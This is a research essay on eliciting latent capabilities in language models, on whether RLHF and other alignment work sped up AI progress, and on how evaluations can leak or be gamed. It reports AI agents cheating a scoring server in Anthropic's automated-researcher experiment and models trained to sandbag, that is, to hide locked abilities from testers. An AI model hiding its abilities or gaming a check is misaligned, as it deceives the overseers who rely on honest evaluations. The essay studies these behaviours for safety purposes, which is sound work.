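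A researcher might reason in a circle by calling a task "elicited" just because the model learned it quickly. The best evidence against this circularity is that teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication, lowered the information thresholds for later training by a factor of about 10 to 100. Randomly shuffling the correct answers reduced EDL almost to zero, so EDL doesn't just measure training effort.

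*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reached a similar conclusion by limiting how much of a model could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred weights seem far too few to store a new skill, but they may be enough to elicit one the model already has.

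EDL depends on the training algorithm, and it can make a model that is only learning the answer format look as if it is learning the task. Most of the argument about revealing and teaching concerns reinforcement learning, but Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning and say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further work.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

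Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the trained models can solve any problems that their starting models can't. It compares the models by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct.

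The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During training, the score for single attempts rose while the score for 256 attempts fell.

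Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90%, but the model stops trying the approach that worked for B, so its success rate on B falls to zero. The average score for one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

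Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME24, a mathematics competition, they found one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge clearly. Guessing could hardly explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the base models, because their prompts included no worked examples.

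Researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made a model's existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. This fits the earlier experiment in which two opening tokens helped an untrained model about as much as 100 steps of reinforcement learning did. Distillation from a stronger model, however, did extend what the student could solve.

An ability that appears once in hundreds of attempts is not much use unless someone can recognise the right answer. Researchers can count such a problem as solved because they have an answer key, but a user without one can't tell which attempt is correct.

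Improving reliability can also make long tasks feasible, because errors compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task about one time in three. Training may not have taught the model any new step, but the old model would not have completed the task in any realistic number of attempts.

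Longer training runs offer a more direct reply. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion weights on a wide range of problems. The method included periodically resetting the reference model, an earlier copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. The paper reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains are big for a small model, but they don't refute Yue and colleagues, who also expect training to raise scores. The disagreement is about what the starting model could have done with many attempts. The starting model also wasn't a base model, because it had already learned to reason by distillation.

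*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts them, claiming that reinforcement learning can take reasoning beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum. A curriculum could plausibly help because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that happen. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts in training, the chance of at least one success is about 0.16%, so it usually learns nothing. Practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on the hard one enough that some attempts succeed and can be rewarded.

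Yue and colleagues limited their claim to the methods of the time, and suggested that larger training runs and repeated interaction with an environment might add new abilities. Their mathematics experiments used public training runs on models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The evidence that reinforcement learning mostly improved reliability is fairly strong for such runs, but it applies much less to the largest commercial models, whose developers now put far more computing power into reinforcement learning.

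### Tests with a locked ability

Researchers usually can't score an elicitation method, because they don't know the best a model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models did no better than a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to reach the score the models got with the password without using it.

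| What the testers had | How much ability they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of tasks with long answers | Often most of it, from a single demonstration; in code criticism, never all of it |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model | Part of it, and often far from all, however many demonstrations they used |
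| No demonstrations, but a way to mark answers | Most of it in programming and code criticism; much less in mathematics when the model's first attempts were very poor |

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked abilities on others. For example, demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the rest, and some abilities came back even when they were locked with a different password. This is encouraging for testers, who may have good examples for only part of a dangerous task. But examples from an area that had never been locked helped little, so testers need to know roughly which areas are locked.

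Newer methods have not displaced fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a method that intervenes in a model's internal activity instead of training it. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability. The method matched fine-tuning across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, although earlier work had found that such interventions failed. The paper still describes fine-tuning as the most reliable of the methods that change a model's weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted elicitation approach.

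The poor results with weak demonstrations are the most worrying. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for some dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If those demonstrations were much worse than the best Claude 3 could do, the tests may have underestimated it. The problem grows as models improve, because eventually nobody may be able to write a demonstration as good as the best work the model is capable of. Testers can then use reinforcement learning, but only if they can recognise a good answer and the model sometimes produces one.

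Real hidden abilities may also be harder to find than these locked ones. The researchers trained their models specifically on each task before hiding the ability, which probably made it easy to bring back. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. An ability that a model picked up by accident and has never used since could take even more.

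### Why there is no known upper bound

One well-checked success can show that a model is able to do a task, but to show that it is unable, testers would have to rule out every prompt, scaffold and set of training examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nobody can try them all, and there is no known theory of neural networks for working out which to ignore. Two researchers who co-wrote the chain-of-thought paper failed to get a model to reverse a short list, and a third succeeded.

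Testers also can't try methods that don't exist yet. A team that tested GPT-3 thoroughly in 2020 would probably not have used chain of thought, because few people knew of it. The best score anyone has obtained is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, even if the testers were skilled and had plenty of time.

Developers can still argue that particular outsiders are unlikely to get more out of a model than they did. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. A developer can prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and build scaffolds for it, which is convenient because the same model can be used for many tests. Or the developer can fine-tune a model for one dangerous task, which takes more work but doesn't rely on finding the right prompt. Either way, the comparison with outsiders depends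 on labour and skills. If experts with a large budget fail to get dangerous help from a model, an amateur with a small budget will probably fail too, at least for now. Their failure is weak evidence about what a bigger team could do, or the same amateur three years later with better public tools.

Trends are another rough guide. If models improve steadily at a kind of task, and a model stays close to the trend under a wide range of elicitation methods, a new prompt seems unlikely to produce a sudden leap. But this is a judgement about probability, and a single such leap would prove it wrong.

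### Is there a large overhang?

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied openly released models at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued in 2025 that existing models had a lot of untapped ability and that companies were adding more. A developer can have its researchers explore the current model or build the next one, and competition pushes it towards building. When OpenAI released GPT-3, people had not yet discovered most of what it could do, and Alfour expected the same of later models. Others who share this view contrast models that are among the most capable for only months with BERT, a 2018 Google model that thousands of researchers studied for years.

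If Alfour is right, rules that require developers to stop when a model reaches a certain level of ability may take effect too late, because the model may already be well past that level when a test first detects it. He also warned that measuring the overhang would make AI more capable, because techniques that reveal hidden ability in an old model would probably work on newer ones.

His critics thought that developers had already taken most of the easy gains. One guessed that the overhang of unused abilities had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning draws out a model's abilities on the tasks used in training. Performance on those tasks also gives a rough upper limit for messier work, since a cautious tester can assume that the model would do as well there with proper elicitation. The critic thought that spending far more on computation for each answer might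 give today's users the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at an impractical cost.

Another critic asked for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with a better scaffold. In this critic's experience, models failed on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because their reasoning was shallow. Alfour replied that people know much more about using models than they did three years earlier, so failing to think of an example now proves little. This reply is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he could dismiss any failure to find an example in the same way.

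METR's experiments with GPT-4 have been used to support nearly opposite conclusions about elicitation. Critics pointed out that METR's months of work on scaffolds produced only a small and uncertain gain, while OpenAI's post-training produced a large one. An outsider would have done better to wait six months for the developer's next version. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI abilities, cites METR as evidence that differences in elicitation are much larger than differences between model versions.

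The disagreement is largely about whether post-training counts as elicitation. If it does, the GPT-4 base model had an enormous elicitation gap, and OpenAI closed much of it before release. If post-training is instead part of making the model, outsiders had little left to elicit. METR's result is good evidence that outsiders find it hard to improve on a competent developer's work, but not that the developer has found every improvement.

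The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 supports Alfour more directly. Even one of his critics took it as a sign of an overhang in post-training. But finding a better way to use today's models doesn't show that every earlier model had the same hidden ability. Chain of thought, for instance, gave little benefit to small early models.

A critic suggested a more useful test, which is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used everything they now know. The evidence so far is mixed. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which shows that a small technical choice can hide a lot of ability. But the next model scored far higher even in the harness that had held Sol back. In coding, critics noted that Claude Opus 4 solved about 67% of a benchmark's problems with only a shell, compared with 74% in a better setup,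 so an elaborate scaffold could add little.

The overhang therefore probably varies a lot by task. It seems modest in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check and developers have trained their models heavily. It may be much larger for tasks that developers care less about. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, for example, the company attributed many of the model's mistakes to a lack of careful prompts and convenient business tools. The overhang may also be larger for dangerous tasks, since developers have little reason to train models to do them well. One critic who doubted that the overhang was growing still thought that a moderate effort might make models much more helpful to someone developing biological weapons.

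### Rules that depend on testing before release

Under many safety policies, developers test a model before release and choose safeguards based on the results. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that this works less well as more progress comes from "non-model gains", which are improvements from neither pre-training nor standard post-training.

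Inference gain comes from using more computation when a model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, although Gemini 3 was generally the better model. This matters for safety because DeepSeek released the weights. A developer can monitor people who use its model through an API, but has much less control over copies that run on other people's computers.

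Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for narrow purposes. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on a model don't add much that is new. But a scaffold that does add something new can spread freely once people know how to build it.

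Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues think this gain could be large, but admit it is very hard to estimate. They cite the survey by Davidson and colleagues, in which specialised data sometimes gave the same improvement as a thousandfold increase in training compute. However, the survey drew on published research, so it can't be used to estimate what secret material would add.

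Testers can't find the highest level a model could reach, so Goemans and colleagues favour the easier question of what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. For a lone amateur with a month and a few thousand dollars, testers might use public scaffolds and a modest amount of computation. For a government-backed group, they might fine-tune the model and spend months on tools. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, and a report that gave only "pass" would leave out that difference.

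At least one developer's safety framework already ties the resources spent on elicitation to those of the people who might misuse each ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the framework, scores this part of it at 75% and recommends more detail on what resources the developer assumes such people have and how much compute it uses for fine-tuning.

A result under this standard can also go out of date. A scaffold that takes experts six months to build today may be free to download next year, letting an amateur do what only experts could do before. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to watch benchmark leaderboards and public forums for new techniques after release, and to repeat their tests when these appear. They also recommend forecasting how far a model might still improve. They expect this to work better for inference gains, which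 may follow regular trends, than for scaffolds.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI and cyber-attacks, recommends that developers publish test results as lower bounds and state how they elicited the model's performance. It also recommends more thorough testing before developers release a model's weights, because they will have no control over the model afterwards.

Goemans and colleagues would extend some duties to companies other than the model's developer. For example, a business that builds a coding agent much more capable than the model inside it could test the agent and add safeguards. Cloud companies might also look for unusual patterns of computation that suggest misuse, though this raises serious privacy and legal problems. Sharing duties would suit a developer like Google, but under the proposal the developer would still have its own duty to test.

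One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. Big Sleep and other well-known systems used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models may be enough. Goemans and colleagues answer that even if the most capable systems still need the best models, non-model gains let people do more with widely available ones, which increases the number of people who could cause serious harm. They want to keep model-level rules and add to them.

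This reply mostly concedes that the strongest base models determine the highest level of ability. It also doesn't show that non-model gains are the main reason widely available systems are improving, since the open models themselves keep getting better. But whichever cause is bigger, regulators have a problem if they rely on a single test before release. A model that fails to do something dangerous in that test may be able to do it a year later, with the same weights, because someone has built a better scaffold.

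## Alignment methods that made models more useful

RLHF is the most cited example of safety research that made AI systems more capable. Alignment researchers developed it, and the leading AI companies later adopted it because it made their models more useful. Critics credit it with the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and with the race between companies that followed. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thinks most of that would have happened anyway.

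### Why alignment researchers wanted human feedback

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for doing well at a task, so somebody has to define "doing well" in a form a computer can check. A game's score already does this, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. Christiano's alternative was to have people judge what the system does and to train it towards the behaviour they judge best.

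He expected simple versions of this to have problems with very capable systems. People can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a system might behave well until it had a chance to cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. The remedies he had in mind, such as having other AI systems help the human judges, also depended on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought such learning was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on those problems.

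In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human feedback to train AI systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The systems had no access to the real reward, such as the game's score. Instead, people watched pairs of short clips of the systems' behaviour and chose the better one. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour.

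Applying RLHF to language models took longer. Christiano helped build a prototype in 2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. An OpenAI team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, and later work on summarising text brought the method close to commercial use.

### From rankings to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts.

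The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. The team used these to train a reward model, which gives every response a number r. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

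If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had not used in training, the models predicted about 70% of the choices. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models could not have done much better.

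In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, and reinforcement learning changes its weights to increase the average of

r − β × log(p_new / p_old).

p_new is the probability the model now gives its response, p_old is the probability the imitation model gave it, and β is a constant. Without the second term, training could drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. With β = 0.1, a response that has become 100 times as likely has about 0.46 subtracted from its reward.

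### A small model that people preferred to a large one

OpenAI's contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the responses of a 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Training this larger InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI could help its customers more cheaply by aligning existing models than by training bigger ones.

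"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Nearly all of InstructGPT's fine-tuning examples were in English, so the gain apparently came from learning to follow instructions in general. The model could already write French from GPT-3's training.

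The raters judged how well each response served the person asking, and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, so the result doesn't mean that the small model knew more than the large one. GPT-3 did noticeably better when its prompt included worked examples, and raters then preferred InstructGPT at equal size 71% of the time, down from 85%. But two researchers had spent only an hour each looking for that prompt, and a longer search might have reduced InstructGPT's lead further.

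InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text, in 21% of cases compared with 41%. This improvement made the model safer and also more useful to businesses for summarising documents.

Other results fit the word "alignment" less well. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful text, but much more than GPT-3 when they asked for toxic text. The contractors who ranked responses for training had put helpfulness first, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when they were harmful.

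### Did RLHF cause ChatGPT's success?

Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. In January 2023, Christiano defended his earlier work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits at the time, and that training models to imitate good responses worked nearly as well.

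Soon after ChatGPT's release, one critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. In the critic's view, companies had struggled to sell chatbots because they couldn't stop the bots from saying offensive things. RLHF helps with this because raters can easily mark down bad responses, whereas it is hard to write enough examples to prevent them. According to the critic, Anthropic, which many former OpenAI employees had joined, was the only laboratory besides OpenAI that had built its own RLHF system.

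Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and put it on a free website, whereas earlier models had been mainly for developers. Most people had not noticed how good language models had become, so the first easy way to try one was bound to surprise them. He thought a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

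Comparing two OpenAI models comes close to testing this. The company trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out about a week before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested 003 was a real but modest improvement over 002. A commenter in the forum discussion *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT* reported that 003 was "a bit better" on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA.

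The comparison can't settle the argument. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so 003 may have had better data as well as a different training method. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so at best the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds to a simpler use of the same feedback. TriviaQA is a particularly weak test, because RLHF is not meant to teach facts. An average score is also weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it, which is where the critic expected RLHF to matter most.

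The InstructGPT experiment is a cleaner comparison because its models all came from GPT-3. Raters preferred the full InstructGPT to the version trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. That is a bigger difference than "nearly as well" suggests, although the full version had also learned from thousands of extra rankings. These are only ratings, so we can't infer from them how many users ChatGPT would have lost without RLHF.

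A month after the exchange began, the critic cited Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was notorious for hostile replies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, Sydney showed what the next best method produced, and no company could sell it. Others answered that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also read web pages, which gave users another way to manipulate it. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because how it was trained is a guess.

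According to Christiano, Anthropic had trained an assistant very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out, but used it only for research, and it attracted almost no public attention. RLHF was therefore not enough to set off a race without a public product, though the product may still have needed RLHF to succeed.

The two sides also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed the method. Christiano thought so. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he argued that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models anyway. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed out of that work if people had warned him about its commercial effects. The critic recalled that safety researchers used to justify working on RLHF by saying that it might not happen without them.

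That recollection shows a weakness in some defences of RLHF. If others would have built it just as soon, alignment researchers did little harm by building it, but also little good. Christiano's position is more consistent. He says that RLHF was always going to happen, and that developing it earlier brought forward both its commercial effects and the research that builds on it.

RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better and easier to release. But chatbots probably wouldn't have stayed obscure for years without it, because the models were improving quickly and companies could train them on example conversations.

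### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

In process supervision, people or another model judge every step of a solution, while in outcome supervision only the final answer is judged. If a model makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out, outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the mistakes. Process supervision marks both faulty steps, so the model learns more from the same attempt.

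Some alignment researchers like process supervision, which means supervising a model's individual reasoning steps, because it rewards reasoning that people have checked. A system rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways nobody would approve of. Experiments in narrow settings such as mathematics found that supervising steps also produced more correct answers.

The connection between process supervision and later reasoning models is mostly conjecture. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, some alignment researchers called it the strongest evidence yet that rewarding individual reasoning steps improves both ability and safety. They cited a fourfold improvement on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. But OpenAI did not disclose in its public documents whether it had used process supervision. The method may have helped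 some companies, but reasoning models did not depend on it, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason at length without any rewards for individual steps.

### Feedback from an AI with written principles

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaces many of them with judgements from a language model. The developer writes a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own responses. For the reinforcement learning stage, a model compares pairs of responses according to the principles, and its choices train the reward model.

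The procedure's original purpose was to make assistants less harmful without asking people to read large amounts of harmful text, but it can be applied to other qualities. A developer can replace "choose the less harmful response" with "choose the clearer explanation" and use the same program to improve a product, at a much lower cost than hiring raters.

It is less clear how much this work sped up the wider use of AI-written training data. Companies had strong reasons to try such data anyway, since it is cheap and plentiful. One supporter of using it for alignment is optimistic for this reason, since companies might accept a safety method that resembles what they already do. Those same incentives suggest that the work's effect on wider use was small, because companies already moving in this direction would soon have found the technique themselves.

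### Interpretability and model design

Interpretability research could help engineers design better models by showing them which parts of a network are useful. The usual example is H3, a language model design from December 2022. Interpretability researchers had described induction heads, parts of a network that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in its input. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". H3's designers tested other kinds of network on small tasks like this, found they did poorly, and built a new component to fix this.

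The H3 case shows that ideas from interpretability can reach model designers, but not that they made leading systems more capable. In early 2023, a critic who was very worried about safety work speeding up AI said he could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability. Christiano was less sure that the field was harmless, and expected any work that really explained what models do internally to have some commercial value. A large spillover from interpretability is plausible, but few documented cases support that prediction so far.

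### Automated alignment researchers

A more recent case is harder to separate from ordinary AI research because the product is a research agent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

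Success is measured by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score).

For example, a weak model might score 60% on a task where the strong model could reach 80%. If the strong model scores 75% after the weak model teaches it, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75.

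Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents had a shared forum, a place to run code and a server that scored their ideas. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The methods did not always work on other tasks or models. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its commercial training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers found and disqualified such entries.

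The agents proposed hypotheses, wrote training code, ran small experiments before large ones and shared their findings. Almost any project to improve a language model needs these skills. Other developers can also use the experiment's lessons about managing such agents. Giving each agent a different vague starting point helped a lot, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas. Making them follow a fixed workflow hurt their progress.

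These skills may be more useful for capabilities research than for alignment research. Anthropic chose a problem with a single score that a computer could calculate, and warned that most alignment problems are much less tidy. Capabilities work more often has a clear score, such as accuracy on a benchmark. The problem Anthropic chose also overlaps with capabilities work, since getting a strong model to perform at its best under poor supervision is a form of elicitation.

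Still, the experiment probably added little to what such agents can do. Claude Opus 4.6 was already a general-purpose model, and the researchers gave it tools and instructions without training it to do research. Capabilities would increase more if companies trained models specifically for alignment research, because the same training would probably make them better at designing their successors.

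### Negative alignment taxes

Researchers call the performance that a model loses through safety training an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = general score before safety training − general score after it.

If a model scores 70 before safety training and 66 after it, the alignment tax is 4 points. If it scores 73 afterwards, the tax is −3, which means the training has made the model more capable.

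RLHF has both reduced and improved models' capabilities. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as models earned higher rewards, and that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between reward and capability.

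Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that RLHF severely reduced the performance of small models but produced "alignment bonuses" in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. After RLHF, the larger models did better than before on prompts without worked examples and equally well on prompts with them. This suggests that RLHF mainly served as a substitute for the examples. RLHF also improved programming in models fine-tuned on code, probably because they followed instructions better.

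Alignment training does not always make newer systems more capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a reasoning model on two different sets of safety examples. The safer of the two resulting models lost more general ability.

A negative tax offers hope that companies will adopt an alignment method without being forced to. Competition makes it hard for companies to keep a precaution that makes their products worse, since competitors can skip it. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax for this reason. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests adding synthetic text to a model's training data to improve its alignment, also argues that developers are more likely to use safety methods that are simple and do little damage to general ability. Some alignment researchers even recommend looking for methods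 with negative taxes, because they expect companies to build more capable AI regardless.

The negative tax can also be read as another name for the spillover. A method that spreads because it improves products also makes every product that uses it more capable, and companies have no commercial reason to check whether it still makes systems safe as they become more powerful. Some critics add that RLHF hides problems because it trains models to avoid only the behaviour that people recognise as bad. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF or with deliberately weak supervision, and that without RLHF companies would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes.

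The same alignment method can have a positive or negative alignment tax, depending on the comparison. An assistant trained to be helpful and harmless is far more useful than a base model, so the tax looks negative. But a company could also train an assistant only to be helpful. That assistant could do more for its users than one that refuses some requests, so the tax on harmlessness is probably positive. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found a tension between the two goals, though larger reward models handled both better. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to adopt the part of RLHF that makes models helpful, but need some other reason, such as their reputation or the law, to keep the part that makes them refuse.

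## Evaluations and benchmarks: tests that can also improve what they test

A test for dangerous ability means little unless the testers get close to the best the model can do. A model that fails to break into a server in a careless test may still succeed with someone more careful running it. A good evaluator therefore improves the prompts, builds a scaffold, adds tools and fixes whatever makes the model fail for trivial reasons. The same work would help a company that wants the model to maintain its servers, and if the evaluator publishes the method, the company can copy it.

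### The evaluator's dilemma

In 2025, Alfour used this problem to argue against two evaluation projects, METR and AI Village. AI Village lets the public watch agents attempt open-ended tasks on computers. In his view, evaluators either miss the relevant abilities and create false confidence, or do "public competitive elicitation & amplification work".

Evaluators sometimes miss abilities, or at least fail to rule them out. METR had ten days to test OpenAI's o1, which was apparently too little time to fix failures that had little to do with the model's capability. Small changes to the scaffold had already improved its performance substantially, so METR could not confidently say what the limit of its abilities was.

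The other half of the dilemma drew more objections. METR's months of work on GPT-4 had improved it much less than OpenAI's own post-training had. If evaluators find so little that developers have missed, they give competitors little to copy. Alfour answered that METR doesn't build coding agents for a living, and pointed to products such as Cursor and Claude Code as evidence that specialists can get more out of models. But METR later found that Claude Code didn't significantly outperform a simple agent loop, at least on METR's own tasks.

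Small gains are only partly reassuring, because an evaluator who was bad at elicitation would also find few techniques worth copying. The dilemma is probably worse for abilities that developers have no commercial reason to train. Thousands of engineers have looked for better ways to make models write code, so an evaluator is unlikely to find one first, but may well be the first to work out how to get a model through a difficult laboratory procedure.

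Evaluators can lower the risk by testing only what other people are about to try. In 2023, somebody told AutoGPT, a hobbyist's agent built on OpenAI's models, to destroy humanity, and called the result ChaosGPT. One forum commenter argued that imitating such an agent in a controlled test before a model's release is clearly good if somebody would soon build one anyway. Building a much better version than anyone would have tried is harder to defend, and evaluators can't always tell beforehand which they are doing.

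Another commenter suggested that AutoGPT's makers took inspiration from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks that described tests by ARC Evals, which later became METR. The commenter guessed that this saved no more than a few weeks, since the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, were already doing similar things. This is hearsay, but the estimate is plausible in such a crowded field.

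### How a benchmark becomes a target

A benchmark can lead to better models even if its creators do no elicitation. Suppose a safety group publishes 100 tasks in which an agent has to repair a badly configured server, and the best model completes 20. Developers who had never thought about server repair now know that their models are bad at it. They can also use the score to see quickly whether a change in training helped. And because a program checks each repair, a developer can buy or generate thousands of similar tasks and use the check as the reward in reinforcement learning.

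Scores can also rise because a model memorised solutions from the web during training. This makes the scores unreliable as a measure of ability, but it isn't a capability spillover, because the model can't do anything new. If the benchmark leads developers to train a model on new tasks of the same kind, that is a spillover, because the model gets better at repairing servers.

Critics have raised both possibilities about METR's time horizons, which rest mostly on a collection of software tasks called HCAST. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that METR used in its original measurements. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Witkin infers that models have almost certainly seen the public solutions. He doesn't show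 how much this helped them, and METR's current set of tasks is larger.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, describes how a developer could deliberately train a model for a longer time horizon. It counts only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced that year. METR's paper on HCAST describes every task, and most of those in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could therefore order training material on those two subjects and add it to post-training.

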